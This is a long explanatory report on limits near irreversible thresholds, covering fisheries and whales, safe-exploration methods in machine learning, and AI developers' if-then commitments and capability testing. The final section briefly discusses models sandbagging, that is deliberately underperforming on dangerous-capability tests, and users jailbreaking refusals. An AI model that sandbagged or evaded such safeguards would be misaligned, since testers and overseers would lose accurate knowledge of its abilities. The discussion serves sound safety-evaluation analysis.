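The variance is about 1.3 if half of each deviation remains, about 5.3 if nine-tenths remains, and about 50 if 99 per cent remains. A manager who sees such a rise may be able to retreat in time, but she may not see it if she has been suppressing the variation.

Carpenter and colleagues list further drawbacks of steady control. Managers learn little from a system that stays within a narrow range, as the sockeye fishery showed. A system that has not been under stress may lose its ability to withstand it. Farming can also become too specialised. In the Goulburn–Broken catchment in Australia, irrigators adapted well to the ups and downs of a few valuable crops, but their standardised methods made the groundwater salty and brought the whole region close to a threshold.

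The main result comes from a small family of models, each with a built-in threshold, and the authors say that more complex systems need further research. They recommend tolerating variation within the limits of the safe operating space, not more pollution or larger average catches. In his university's account of the work (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2015), Carpenter suggests trying alternatives that "seem sensible and safe", but it is hard for a manager who doesn't know where the edge is to judge which alternatives are safe.

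### The risk in moving from 40 to 45

Suppose a manager can set the pressure on a system anywhere from 0 to 100, and the system collapses for good if the pressure passes an edge somewhere on that scale. At first, she thinks the edge is equally likely to be anywhere. Long experience then shows her that 40 is safe, so the edge must be between 40 and 100, and every point in that range is still equally likely.

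Moving to 45 takes her across the edge if it is in the first 5 of the remaining 60 units, which has a chance of 5 ÷ 60, or 8.3 per cent. She might hope to reduce this chance by moving one unit at a time and checking after each step.

| Step | Chance of crossing, if safe so far | Chance of having crossed by the end of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 41 | 1 in 60 | 1.7% |
| 41 to 42 | 1 in 59 | 3.3% |
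| 42 to 43 | 1 in 58 | 5.0% |
| 43 to 44 | 1 in 57 | 6.7% |
| 44 to 45 | 1 in 56 | 8.3% |

The total risk is the same. After each safe step, she knows only that the edge was not in the unit she just crossed. She learns where it is when she steps over it, and by then she can no longer use the information.

A run of successes should not make her bolder either. If she reaches 45 safely, the next five units carry a risk of 5 in 55, or 9.1 per cent, and the five after that carry 10 per cent. These figures assume she is sure that an edge exists and thinks it equally likely to be anywhere. She might instead doubt that there is one. *The Treatment of Uncertainty and Learning in the Economics of Natural Resource and Environmental Management* (LaRiviere, Kling and colleagues, 2018) calls this model uncertainty and gives the example of fishery managers who don't know whether a stock has a collapse threshold.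 If she starts with even odds that there is no edge, the move to 45 carries a 4.2 per cent risk, and after a safe arrival the next five units carry 4.3 per cent. The risk rises slightly because any edge is now closer, which outweighs the small drop in the probability that one exists.

She may also misjudge her own position, as managers can misjudge the size of a stock. If the point she thinks is 45 is really 48, the risk of the move is 8 in 60, or 13.3 per cent.

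Whether the move is worth making depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Suppose the system is worth as much as its setting while it survives, so that it is worth 40 at 40 and 45 at 45, and nothing once it has collapsed. The average value of moving to a setting y is then

average value = y × (100 − y) ÷ 60

Staying at 40 is worth 40, moving to 45 is worth 41.25 on average, and moving to 50 is worth 41.67 on average, the most of any setting. A manager who considers only the average would therefore accept a one-in-six chance of losing the system for an average gain of less than 2. She would also have no reason to stop at 45 on the way, because 50 would still be the best setting after she reached 45 safely, and stopping would only delay the benefit.

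The answer changes if a collapse does damage beyond the loss of the system. If that further damage is 40, moving to 45 is worth only 37.9 on average, and she should stay at 40. The calculation depends heavily on the damage figure, which may be the number she knows least about if the collapse would be unprecedented.

Economists have a general argument for waiting in such cases. LaRiviere and colleagues explain that an irreversible action has an extra drawback, because it removes the chance to respond to later information. The value of keeping that chance is called option value. But waiting at 40 will not by itself reveal anything about 45, so that information has to come from other sources, such as laboratory work, similar systems or better models.

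Such information could be worth more than any cautious advance. Suppose research shows that the edge is between 60 and 80. The middle of the range is still 70, but the manager can now move to 60 without risk, and the system is worth 60 instead of 41.67. In this example, less uncertainty allows a bolder policy. LaRiviere and colleagues caution that more uncertainty calls for more precaution in some management problems but not in others.

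Climate economists have built this kind of learning into fuller models. In *Watch Your Step* (2014), Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger simulated a policymaker who does not know what temperature would trigger an abrupt, irreversible shift in the climate. As in the example, she learns about higher temperatures only by letting them occur. If the planet warms without a shift, she rules out the temperatures reached so far as triggers. Including possible tipping points raised the optimal carbon tax and lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to half a degree Celsius. The policymaker still allowed some further warming, because avoiding all risk would have been very expensive.

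### When small steps help

Small steps can reduce the risk if a warning comes before the edge. Suppose a reliable sign, such as a sharp rise in variance, appears whenever the system is within two units of collapse. If the manager sees no sign at 40, she knows that the edge is beyond 42, so she can safely move to 41 and look again. By repeating this, she can approach the edge without crossing it. If she jumps to 45 instead, she will cross the edge if it lies between 42 and 45, which has a probability of 3 in 58, or 5.2 per cent. The method works only if the warning distance is larger than the step and she has time to see the sign and act on it.

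Real warnings may not be this reliable. Carpenter and colleagues say that rising variance precedes many kinds of threshold, but one large shock can push a system over the edge before anyone has enough data to detect the rise. In *How Does Knowledge Infrastructure Mobilization Influence the Safe Operating Space*, a study of exploited ecosystems, Mathias, Anderies and Janssen (2019) add that decision makers often have to act before a critical time with knowledge that may be incomplete or biased.

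Small steps can also help without a warning, provided the manager can reverse the crossing. If she moves one unit at a time, she overshoots by at most one unit, while a single jump to 45 could overshoot by five. Small steps don't make a crossing less likely, but they make the damage easier to repair if larger overshoots are harder to repair.

Both arguments assume that the manager soon finds out whether she has crossed the edge. Matti Liski and François Salanié dropped this assumption in *Catastrophes, Delays, and Learning* (2020). In their model, reaching a new level can trigger a catastrophe that arrives only after a random delay. The manager may already have triggered one without knowing it, and how much she can infer from a period without a catastrophe depends on when she tried new levels in the past.

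In the example, suppose a collapse that has begun takes ten years to appear on average, and its chance of appearing each year stays the same until it does. Immediately after the move to 45, the chance that she has triggered a collapse is 8.3 per cent. If none has appeared after ten years, the chance falls to about 3.2 per cent, and after twenty to about 1.2 per cent. If she had moved up another unit every year, she would have reached 55 by the end of the first decade while still knowing little about whether 45 was safe.

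A pause gives a decision-maker better information, but it protects the system only if she can still stop the collapse during the delay. If the collapse cannot be stopped once triggered, she may learn during a ten-year pause whether she has triggered it, but she cannot undo it. It is therefore crucial to know how long people can stay past a boundary, a question that Rockström and colleagues raised. Atmospheric carbon dioxide passed 350 parts per million in the late 1980s, but the decades since offer only limited reassurance because ice sheets can take centuries to respond.

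### Safe exploration in machine learning

Computer scientists working on safe exploration study how a program can experiment without ever trying something harmful, and they have developed methods with mathematical guarantees. One of the best known is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). They applied it to recommending films and to choosing electrical stimulation for spinal cord therapy, where a poor setting could hurt the patient.

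SafeOpt starts with at least one setting already known to be safe. It also needs a score that measures how safe or successful each setting is, a minimum acceptable score, and a limit on how fast the score can change from one setting to the next. After each trial, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the score of every setting, including untested ones, and gives a range for each estimate.

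Suppose the minimum acceptable score is zero and the score can fall by at most 1 for each unit of pressure. At a pressure of 40, the program is confident that the score is at least 6. The score therefore cannot reach zero before 46, so the program may test 46. If it finds that the score there is at least 4, it may go as far as 50. If the score at 50 is at least 1, it may go only to 51, because the permitted step gets shorter as the margin shrinks.

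At each stage, SafeOpt considers safe settings whose trials might prove further settings safe, or which might turn out to be the best so far. It tests the one with the most uncertain score. Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability set in advance, the program will never test a setting that scores below the minimum and will find one close to the best it can safely reach. It may miss a better setting on the far side of a harmful region, because safe trials cannot reach it.

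So a program can find an edge without crossing it if the score falls gradually enough for the program to measure its distance from the edge. The 40-to-45 example lacks such a score, since the system looks equally healthy at every setting until it collapses. Even with a score, the program needs the correct limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose the score actually falls by 1 per unit up to 43 and by 3 per unit after that. It would then be −6 at 46, a setting the program had calculated was safe. Trials below 43 would not have revealed the steeper fall.

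SafeOpt also treats each trial as separate, so the program can always go back to an earlier setting. A robot may not be able to. A rover could drive into a crater whose floor is safe but whose walls are too steep to climb. Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause addressed this problem in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) and tested their method on digital terrain maps with a simulated rover.

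Their program enters a new place only if it can predict with confidence that the place is safe and that safe routes lead there and back. They proved that, with high probability, it explores everywhere it can reach under these conditions and never enters an unsafe place or gets stuck. The proof again assumes a safe starting set and a safety measure that varies smoothly. It also assumes that the result of each action is known in advance, so that the program can plan the way back before it sets out. A rover that might slide unpredictably down a slope would not meet this condition.

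### Traps

These methods avoid danger by ruling out anything they cannot show to be safe. Some theories of learning set a stricter standard, requiring a program to eventually do as well as possible in any environment it meets. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter showed the consequences of this requirement in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021).

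Cohen and colleagues studied reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards which actions to take. Such a program is asymptotically optimal if its performance approaches the best still possible from its current situation. They proved that, under one further assumption, a program guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate, including environments with chance events, will with probability 1 eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

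The reason is that the program can never finish exploring. There is always some possible environment that fits everything it has seen so far and gives a much larger reward for an action it has been avoiding. To be sure of doing well in that environment too, it must keep trying the action from time to time. In another environment with the same history, the action leads into a trap, a situation with no way out. If the trap stays within reach, the program will eventually enter it. The program can avoid the trap only by losing the power to reach it, which is roughly what "incapacitated" means here.

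A program that is destroyed does not violate the guarantee, because the standard compares its performance with the best still possible, and after destruction nothing better is possible.

The further assumption is that the environment never offers a future of almost perfect reward. A program that already had such a future could stop exploring, because no untried action could noticeably improve on it.

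Much reinforcement learning research avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity, which means roughly that a program can always get from any situation to any other. Under that assumption, every mistake is recoverable, so a program can safely try everything. Cohen and colleagues argued that the assumption may have misled researchers about how to explore in dangerous environments. The theorem does not rule out all safe exploration, however. SafeOpt avoids its conclusion because it guarantees only the best setting that safe trials can reach. A manager who always stays below a ceiling likewise gives up learning what lies above it.

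Cohen and colleagues proposed a program called Mentee that also aims for less than asymptotic optimality. It explores by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when the expected information gain is larger. They proved that its performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's, even in environments with traps. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, it did better than both a weak mentor and existing programs that aim for asymptotic optimality. It still needs a mentor who already knows how to avoid traps.

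## Have hard limits held in fisheries and wildlife management?

Fisheries and wildlife agencies have worked under fixed limits for decades, and the limits have failed in three ways. Managers may measure a population wrongly and cross the limit without knowing it. They may move the limit when it costs somebody money, or they may simply ignore it. Better surveys reduce measurement errors, but they do little to stop a government from moving or ignoring a limit.

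### Antarctic krill

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) capped krill catches before the fishery had grown large. In 1991 its members limited the yearly catch in the Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean to 1.5 million tonnes. They worried that boats might take all of it from a small part of that area, so they agreed to set separate limits for smaller areas if the catch passed 620,000 tonnes.

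According to CCAMLR's report on the 2025 season, members arrived at 620,000 tonnes by adding together the largest catch ever made in each subarea. In 2007 they made this figure a cap in its own right, the "trigger level", to apply until they agreed how to divide the full limit among small areas, which they still have not done.

Meanwhile, the full limit has risen to 5.61 million tonnes, while the trigger level has stayed the same. As CCAMLR (2025) acknowledges, the trigger level isn't linked to any estimate of how much krill there is. It is about 1 per cent of the amount that scientists estimated from a large survey in 2000. But the full limit isn't clearly better, because modelling studies suggest that the risk of breaching the commission's conservation principles may increase substantially as catches rise towards it from the trigger level. Members also derived the full limit partly from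 the condition that allows a one-in-ten risk of a depleted spawning stock, but krill numbers vary so much that the risk may be higher than that even without fishing.

For years boats caught far less than the trigger level, so it was never tested. They were restricted by a second rule, which members adopted in 2009. It divided the 620,000 tonnes among four subareas and allowed at most a quarter, 155,000 tonnes, to be caught in the subarea beside the Antarctic Peninsula. The shares added up to more than 100 per cent so that the fleet had some choice of where to fish. The table gives catches in tonnes for the three subareas where boats fished.

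| Season | Antarctic Peninsula | South Orkney Islands | South Georgia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 34,118 | 91,588 | 0 | 125,706 |
| 2020 | 157,081 | 178,382 | 115,318 | 450,781 |
| 2024 | 164,641 | 176,789 | 156,920 | 498,350 |
| 2025 | 359,266 | 260,630 | 5,022 | 624,918 |

From 2013 to 2024 the total catch more than doubled, but the Peninsula catch stayed between 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes every season. The subarea limit therefore held fairly well, although boats exceeded it by 6 per cent in 2024.

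Members had been renewing the division one year at a time, but it expired after they failed to agree on another renewal in 2024. China and Russia blocked the renewal, according to Daily Maverick's *The krill crisis* (2026). The next season, boats caught more than twice the old limit beside the Peninsula.

The trigger level did hold. On 1 August 2025, the fishery closed early for the first time in its history, four months before the season was due to end. Boats had to report their catches every five days, and the final total was only 0.8 per cent over the cap, or about a day and a half of fishing at July's pace. The New Indian Express' *Antarctic krill fishing* (2026) reports that the fleet reached the cap again in 2026 and stopped on 12 August.

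Some members wanted a higher cap. Norway, whose boats took just over half of the 2025 catch, unsuccessfully proposed raising it to 1.2 million tonnes that year. It proposed higher catches again at the 2026 meeting and failed again, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (2026).

The same governments agreed to both rules, and the same boats had to obey them, but the rules differed in what happened when members disagreed. The trigger level stays in force until all the members accept a replacement, whereas the division among subareas lapsed unless they all agreed to keep it. Because the commission decides by consensus, a single member could end the division by objecting to its renewal, and can still block any change to the trigger level.

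The closure does not settle whether the surviving cap is enough. *The Antarctic krill fishery closes for 2026* (2026), by Aker BioMarine, which sells krill products, takes the closure as proof that management works as intended. Tina Schoolmeester, who led a 2026 report on krill management, told The New Indian Express much the same, but added that boats now catch more krill in less time and in fewer places. The commission's Scientific Committee called this concentration "not precautionary", according to The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Krill Fishery Shuts Early for Second Straight Year* (2026).

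The usual concern is for penguins, which have to find krill close to their colonies from about November to March. In 2025, boats took 85 per cent of the Peninsula catch between April and July, after the breeding season. That timing may have spared the penguins the worst of the competition, but scientists know little about how quickly krill drift in to replace those that boats remove.

### Whales

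The International Whaling Commission (IWC) has a commercial catch limit of zero, which has also outlasted every attempt to replace it. In 1982 its members voted for a pause in commercial whaling, known as the moratorium, which took effect in the 1985/86 season. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* gives two of the reasons. Scientists were too uncertain about whale stocks for members to agree on catches, and members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The wording implied that better knowledge might one day allow some catches again.

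The commission's scientists then spent more than eight years developing a rule that could set such catches safely, the Revised Management Procedure. It calculates a catch limit from records of past catches and surveys of living whales. *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, by Japan's RMP Team, describes a safety threshold that sets the catch at zero if the estimated population falls below 54 per cent of carrying capacity, the number of whales the ocean could support without whaling. Scientists tested the procedure on simulated whales, including cases with wrong data and a changing environment. Managers can choose among three settings, under which a typical simulated stock with low productivity ends a century of whaling at 60, 66 or 72 per cent of carrying capacity.

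The procedure also deals with the problem the krill commission has left unsolved. Hammond and Donovan explain in *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission* that it spreads catches over "Small Areas" so that whalers cannot unknowingly take most of their catch from one vulnerable stock. Scientists draw more of these areas when they know less about the boundaries between stocks.

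The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted the procedure and called the main scientific work complete, but barred its use until members had also agreed on inspection, observers and ways to keep total catches within the limits. This was reasonable because the commission had recently learned that the Soviet Union had under-reported its catches on a large scale, including many blue, humpback and right whales. A formula that relies on past catches can go badly wrong when a government falsifies its records, and a catch limit does little without inspection.

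Twelve years of negotiation followed. Members argued over how many international observers to require, how to track ships, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay. Some governments also rejected any link between adopting the scheme and lifting the moratorium, so even a finished scheme might not have led to any whaling. In 2005 Japan proposed a version that would have ended the moratorium. It needed three-quarters of the votes but got 23 in favour, 29 against and 5 abstentions. By 2006 the working group had reached an impasse. The moratorium was still in place after the commission's 2026 meeting, where a draft resolution that opened a path back to commercial whaling was withdrawn on the last day, as *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports.

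The moratorium has lasted forty years as a ceiling, but the commission never got to manage whaling adaptively under a ceiling above zero. Scientists could count whales without killing them and test the procedure for setting catch limits by simulation, so the usual complaint that a total ban prevents anyone from gathering the evidence needed to relax it does not fit this case well. They produced what members had asked for, and the limit did not change. A government that considers whaling wrong has no reason to accept a catch above zero, however good the surveys are.

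The moratorium also binds only countries that accept it. Japan left the whaling convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next month. Japan's RMP Team used the commission's method to calculate yearly limits of 174 sei whales, 187 Bryde's whales and 180 minke whales, each less than 1 per cent of the estimated population. An independent specialist checked the input files. The team chose the 60 per cent setting, the least cautious of the three, which Norway also uses. It also left out some of the possibilities that the commission's scientists had considered, on the ground that they were closer to speculation. That judgement may be fair, but Japan was deciding how to calculate its own limits.

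### North Atlantic right whales

The North Atlantic right whale lives off the east coast of the United States and Canada, and fewer than 400 remain. US law uses the formula for potential biological removal, described earlier, to limit the number of deaths people may cause. For a population this small and endangered, the limit is about 0.7 whales a year.

The National Marine Fisheries Service, the responsible agency, recorded an average of about eight whale deaths and serious injuries a year from human causes between 2016 and 2020. Most of the whales were caught in fishing rope, and the rest were struck by ships. Most carcasses are never found, and a population model that allowed for unseen deaths estimated the true figure at about 31 a year for 2015 to 2019, more than forty times the limit.

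The Marine Mammal Protection Act requires the agency to bring deaths in fishing gear below the limit. In 2021 the agency issued a rule for the lobster and Jonah crab fisheries, meant to cut the risk to whales by at least 60 per cent. Between five and six entanglements were recorded a year, so even a 60 per cent cut in all of them would have left more than two. A federal judge found in 2022 that the agency had broken the law. That December, before stricter rules could follow, Congress added a provision to a spending bill that treated the 2021 rule as sufficient until the end of 2028.

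Lobster crews had argued that new gear would be expensive and that investigators could rarely trace an entanglement to their ropes. The second argument has some merit, since rope found on a whale often has no mark showing its origin. An appeals court also held in 2023 that the agency had been wrong to favor worst-case assumptions in a related analysis under the Endangered Species Act. But uncertainty about which fishery killed a whale does not raise the number of deaths the population can bear. Congress suspended the duty to act on that number without disputing it or changing the formula. The limit still existed, but crews kept fishing under rules that did not meet it.

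### Northern cod

Canada closed its northern cod fishery, off Newfoundland and Labrador, in 1992. Fisheries and Oceans Canada later set a limit reference point for the stock at roughly the average amount of spawning cod in the 1980s. In 2021 the stock was at about half this limit. Under Canadian policy, that put it in the critical zone, where managers should keep catches as low as possible.

In 2023 the department's scientists revised the assessment and lowered the limit. The stock moved from the critical zone into the cautious zone, where policy allows more fishing. In June 2024 the government ended the moratorium and set a commercial catch of 18,000 tonnes, up from about 13,000 tonnes in the small fishery it had allowed the year before. It allowed 38,000 tonnes for 2025.

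The scientists had a serious argument for changing the limit. The old model began in the 1980s, after decades of very heavy fishing, and the old limit was an average from that decade. The new model went back to 1954, so scientists could compare how many young cod had survived when the spawning stock was large and when it was small. This let them estimate more directly the level below which reproduction suffers. Kirkwood and Smith similarly prefer a limit based on a stock's own history to a general rule of thumb.

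Critics objected mainly to the government's decision to lift the moratorium. The stock had grown little since about 2016, so its status had improved because of the new limit. The conservation group Oceana Canada called for the moratorium to stay, and according to later news reports, department officials had also advised the minister to keep it. When a stock has only just left the critical zone, an ordinary survey error could put it back.

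Managers cannot learn without sometimes moving a limit, so the revision is not a failure in itself. One test is whether scientists would have adopted the same method if it had raised the limit and kept the fishery closed. Using a longer record could have raised or lowered the limit, which counts in the revision's favor. The quick increases in catch are harder to defend, because the government did not have to allow fishing so close to the limit just because it had a better estimate of it.

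### Stocks that looked larger than they were

The cod case depends on the assumption that managers know roughly how many fish there are. Graham Edgar and colleagues tested that assumption in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (*Science*, 2024). For each of 230 fisheries around the world, they compared the stock estimate managers had at the time with a later assessment's estimate for the same year.

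Scientists have more information when they make the later estimate. Suppose they estimate in 2010 that a stock holds 30,000 tonnes of fish. Over the next decade, boats catch fewer old fish than that figure would imply, and in 2020 scientists revise the 2010 estimate to 22,000 tonnes. Managers would have set the 2010 catch using the higher number, the same error that pushed the stock in the invented fishery below its limit.

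Edgar and colleagues found that the early estimates were generally too high for stocks that were overfished, of low commercial value or in warming seas. Later assessments showed no recovery in many overfished stocks that had seemed to be recovering. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 85 per cent more stocks than previously recognised had probably collapsed, meaning they had fallen below a tenth of their largest recorded size.

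In a commentary in the same issue, the fisheries scientists Rainer Froese and Daniel Pauly called these apparent improvements "phantom recoveries" and supported the call for more caution. However, the later assessment used in the comparison is also a model, and it may share the earlier one's mistakes or add new ones. If the two differ, at least one is wrong, and the later one is usually closer to the truth. The study also does not show that assessments of valuable, well-studied stocks are badly biased.

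The pattern still matters for limits because the errors were largest for depleted stocks, where they do the most harm. If the estimate of a stock's size stays too high while the stock declines, a harvest control rule cuts the catch too late. A buffer based on the average error across all stocks would be too small for the depleted ones.

### Managed stocks have often recovered

Even so, much of the record is good. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Ray Hilborn and colleagues, 2020) compiles assessments of stocks that supply about half the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were increasing and were above managers' target levels. Where countries had reduced fishing pressure, stocks had generally grown. In regions with less developed management, boats took about three times as large a share of the fish, and stocks were about half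 as abundant.

These findings rest on the same kind of assessment that Edgar and colleagues criticise, so some of the recoveries may be smaller than they seem. Errors in the assessments are unlikely to explain the whole difference between regions, because they would have to be very large and consistently favour the managed regions. Countries with strong management also tend to be richer and have other advantages, so not all of the difference comes from the rules. The comparison cannot show how much fixed limits contributed, since these countries reduced fishing in many ways, including smaller fleets and closed areas.

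The study does not cover the other half of the catch, which had no comparable assessments. Managers of those stocks may not know when a stock has crossed a limit, and many have set no limits.

### What makes a trigger bind

The krill fishery closed when its catch reached a set limit, but fishing continued for years while right whale deaths exceeded theirs. Courtney Schultz and Martin Nie examined this kind of difference in *Decision-making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning* (2012). US land and wildlife agencies often promised to monitor a project and adjust it later, without saying which findings would lead to which adjustments. Schultz and Nie proposed that agencies commit in advance to specific actions if monitoring shows that a specified threshold has been reached. Outsiders could then see whether an agency had kept its commitment and, if the commitment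 was legally binding, ask a court to enforce it.

A California case shows that a written trigger can still fail. The delta smelt is a small, threatened fish that lives where the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers meet. Large pumps there send water to farms and cities and can kill smelt. In 2005 the US Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the pumping would not endanger the species' survival, partly because there was a plan to adjust the pumps when smelt were at risk.

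Under the plan, warning signs such as low smelt numbers or fish close to the pumps prompted a group of biologists to meet. The biologists could recommend less pumping, and a team of managers from several agencies could then accept, change or reject the recommendation. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007), a federal judge held that the Service could not rely on this plan. The warning signs required only a meeting, and no one had to reduce pumping by any amount or by any date, so the protection was not reasonably certain to happen. The judge also faulted the Service for not using the newest survey data, which showed that the smelt had declined further.

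The judge did not reject adaptive management or require the agency to predict every problem. An agency could commit to protecting the fish and still leave room for judgement about how to do it. The krill cap leaves less room for judgement than most limits, since the fishery has to stop at a set catch. Such a strict rule is possible partly because tonnes caught are easy to count. Managers who respond to a less certain sign, such as fish drifting towards a pump, will sometimes need discretion to avoid costly false alarms.

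New Zealand's Supreme Court set out broader conditions in *Sustain Our Sounds v New Zealand King Salmon* (2014). A company wanted to build salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds, a group of sea inlets where waste from the fish might harm the water. It planned to limit feed at first and increase it in stages if monitoring showed no serious harm. Opponents said the authorities knew too little about the water to allow the farms at all.

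The court first asked whether there was enough evidence that a staged approach would reduce the uncertainty and manage the remaining risk. If not, precaution would mean refusing permission. It then listed what an adaptive plan should contain:

- good information about the environment before the project starts;
- effective monitoring of harm, with suitable indicators;
- thresholds that trigger a remedy before the damage becomes too great;
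- harms that people can remedy before they become irreversible.

The court found that the farms' conditions met this standard and let the approval stand. The standard's third requirement calls for a buffer and a remedy tied to the threshold. The smelt plan lacked such a remedy. The fourth requirement is different because nobody can satisfy it by drafting a better permit. A salmon farmer can cut the feed and expect the water to improve. If nobody could undo the harm by the time monitoring detected it, a binding trigger would not help, and the court's reasoning would point towards refusing permission.

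## How does an if-then commitment for AI work?

The salmon company in the Marlborough Sounds had to state in advance which changes in the water would make it cut back. An AI developer that makes an if-then commitment does much the same, but its warning sign is a capability of a model, which the developer hopes to detect before the model has harmed anyone.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023 as "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies by December 2025.

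Holden Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea and privately encouraged companies to adopt it. In September 2024 he explained it to a wider audience in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He took the name "if-then commitments" from an earlier paper. He argued for the idea but also gave a long list of its weaknesses.

### The parts of a commitment

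Karnofsky's example starts with the threat of chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make one capable of mass killing, and few of those people want to. If a model could give a beginner advice as good as a human expert's, far more people would be able to try.

The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, turns this worry into something a tester could check, at least in principle. He sets it at the point where a model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent. He assumes this person has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no specialist training. The threshold depends on the person chosen, since a model might be able to guide a trained biologist long before it could guide a beginner.

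If a model reaches the threshold, the developer needs two kinds of safeguard. First, it must release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from misusing it. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is often not enough, because users can get round the refusals with carefully worded prompts (jailbreaking). Second, it must protect the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves, because anyone who has them can remove the refusals.

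A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the model or even keep a copy of it. But the developer already has a copy once training finishes, so Karnofsky concludes that it would probably have to pause development earlier, when warning signs showed that the threshold was near.

Under this commitment, the developer only has to keep testing until a model reaches the threshold, when all the other duties take effect at once. The slope in a harvest control rule instead reduces the catch gradually as the stock declines. Some companies make the change less abrupt by setting a lower threshold with lighter duties.

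### How people who disagree can sign the same commitment

Experts disagree widely about when dangerous models will arrive. Karnofsky thinks this is a reason to make the commitment conditional, because people can then support it without first agreeing on timing. Someone who expects such models next year can support it because it should soon produce strong safeguards, and someone who thinks they are decades away or will never come can support it because it should require little beyond the tests.

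The commitment also helps a company plan. If its managers expect a model to reach the threshold in two years, they know how long they have to hire security staff and find better defences against jailbreaking.

The two sides still have to agree on which abilities are dangerous enough to justify a delay, which safeguards are good enough, and how many false alarms to tolerate. A sceptic might accept a threshold in principle but object to a test that goes off long before a model reaches it. Karnofsky concedes that probably no version of the framework will be cautious enough for some people who think the danger is huge and close. The dispute about timing can also return, because a company that signed believing it would never have to stop may reconsider when a profitable model comes near the threshold.

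### Why the tests must be easier than the danger

In the ideal test, beginners with basic equipment would try to make a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and testers would compare the two groups' success rates. Nobody can responsibly run that experiment, so testers need substitutes.

Testers can ask beginners to do harmless laboratory tasks that are difficult in similar ways, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model, advising one group by chat while another group works without advice. This shows where beginners get stuck, and so which questions testers should put to a model, though it does not measure any existing model. It might also show that expert advice helps less than people assumed when they described the threat.

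Most tests are much simpler, such as a set of questions about biology or chemistry, which are easier to answer than it is to guide somebody through months of practical work. Suppose any model that could give such guidance would score at least 80 out of 100 on the questions. A model that scores 50 is then below the threshold, but one that scores 85 could be on either side of it. Because the tests are easier, a model should fail them while it is safely below the threshold and begin to pass them before it gets there.

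The developer must then decide what happens if a model passes the test. When Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models in 2024, it deliberately set a low bar, and a pass would have led to discussions with experts and a close reading of the transcripts. This was similar to the delta smelt plan, in which a warning sign led only to a meeting. But Anthropic's policy at the time also specified the safeguards required if the model was actually over the threshold.

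OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two stages. The company first runs automated tests, with scores chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, can then ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or outside assessments. The group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who make the decision.

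A low score is reassuring only if the test drew out the model's full ability. A model that fails a test may pass it with better prompts, more training or extra tools, so OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans either to use test methods that overcome this or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true ability. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it memorised similar problems during training. That can cause an expensive false alarm, but it does not make a dangerous model look safe.

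### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

A developer also has to decide how often to test. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by Karnofsky, called for tests each time a model's effective computation grew fourfold. Effective computation measures the resources used to train a model, counting better training methods as extra computing power. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would flag a model at about a sixth of the effective computation it would need to become dangerous.

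On a scale where the alarm level is 1, the dangerous level is 6. The worst case begins with a model that tests just below the alarm level.

| Test | Effective computation | Does the alarm go off? | Is the model past the dangerous level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Just under 1 | No | No |
| Next test, on schedule | Just under 4 | Yes | No |
| Following test, if the developer misses one | Just under 16 | Yes | Yes |

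If the developer keeps to the schedule, it finds out at just under 4 and can stop. If it misses one test, the model can grow to more than two and a half times the dangerous level before anyone notices.

Even when tests run on schedule, the margin for error is fairly small. A model just under 4 would reach the dangerous level of 6 by growing about half as much again, and Anthropic wanted to keep training during the tests, which uses up some of that margin. Weak testing uses up more. If poor prompts made the alarm go off at 2 instead of 1, a model just under 2 would pass, and by the next test it would have grown to just under 8. In general, the buffer fails in the worst case if weak testing delays the alarm by a factor of more than 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5.

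The arithmetic also assumes that testers can predict how much more capable a model becomes as its effective computation grows. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It said existing methods could not predict the size of a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale (Anthropic, 2026).

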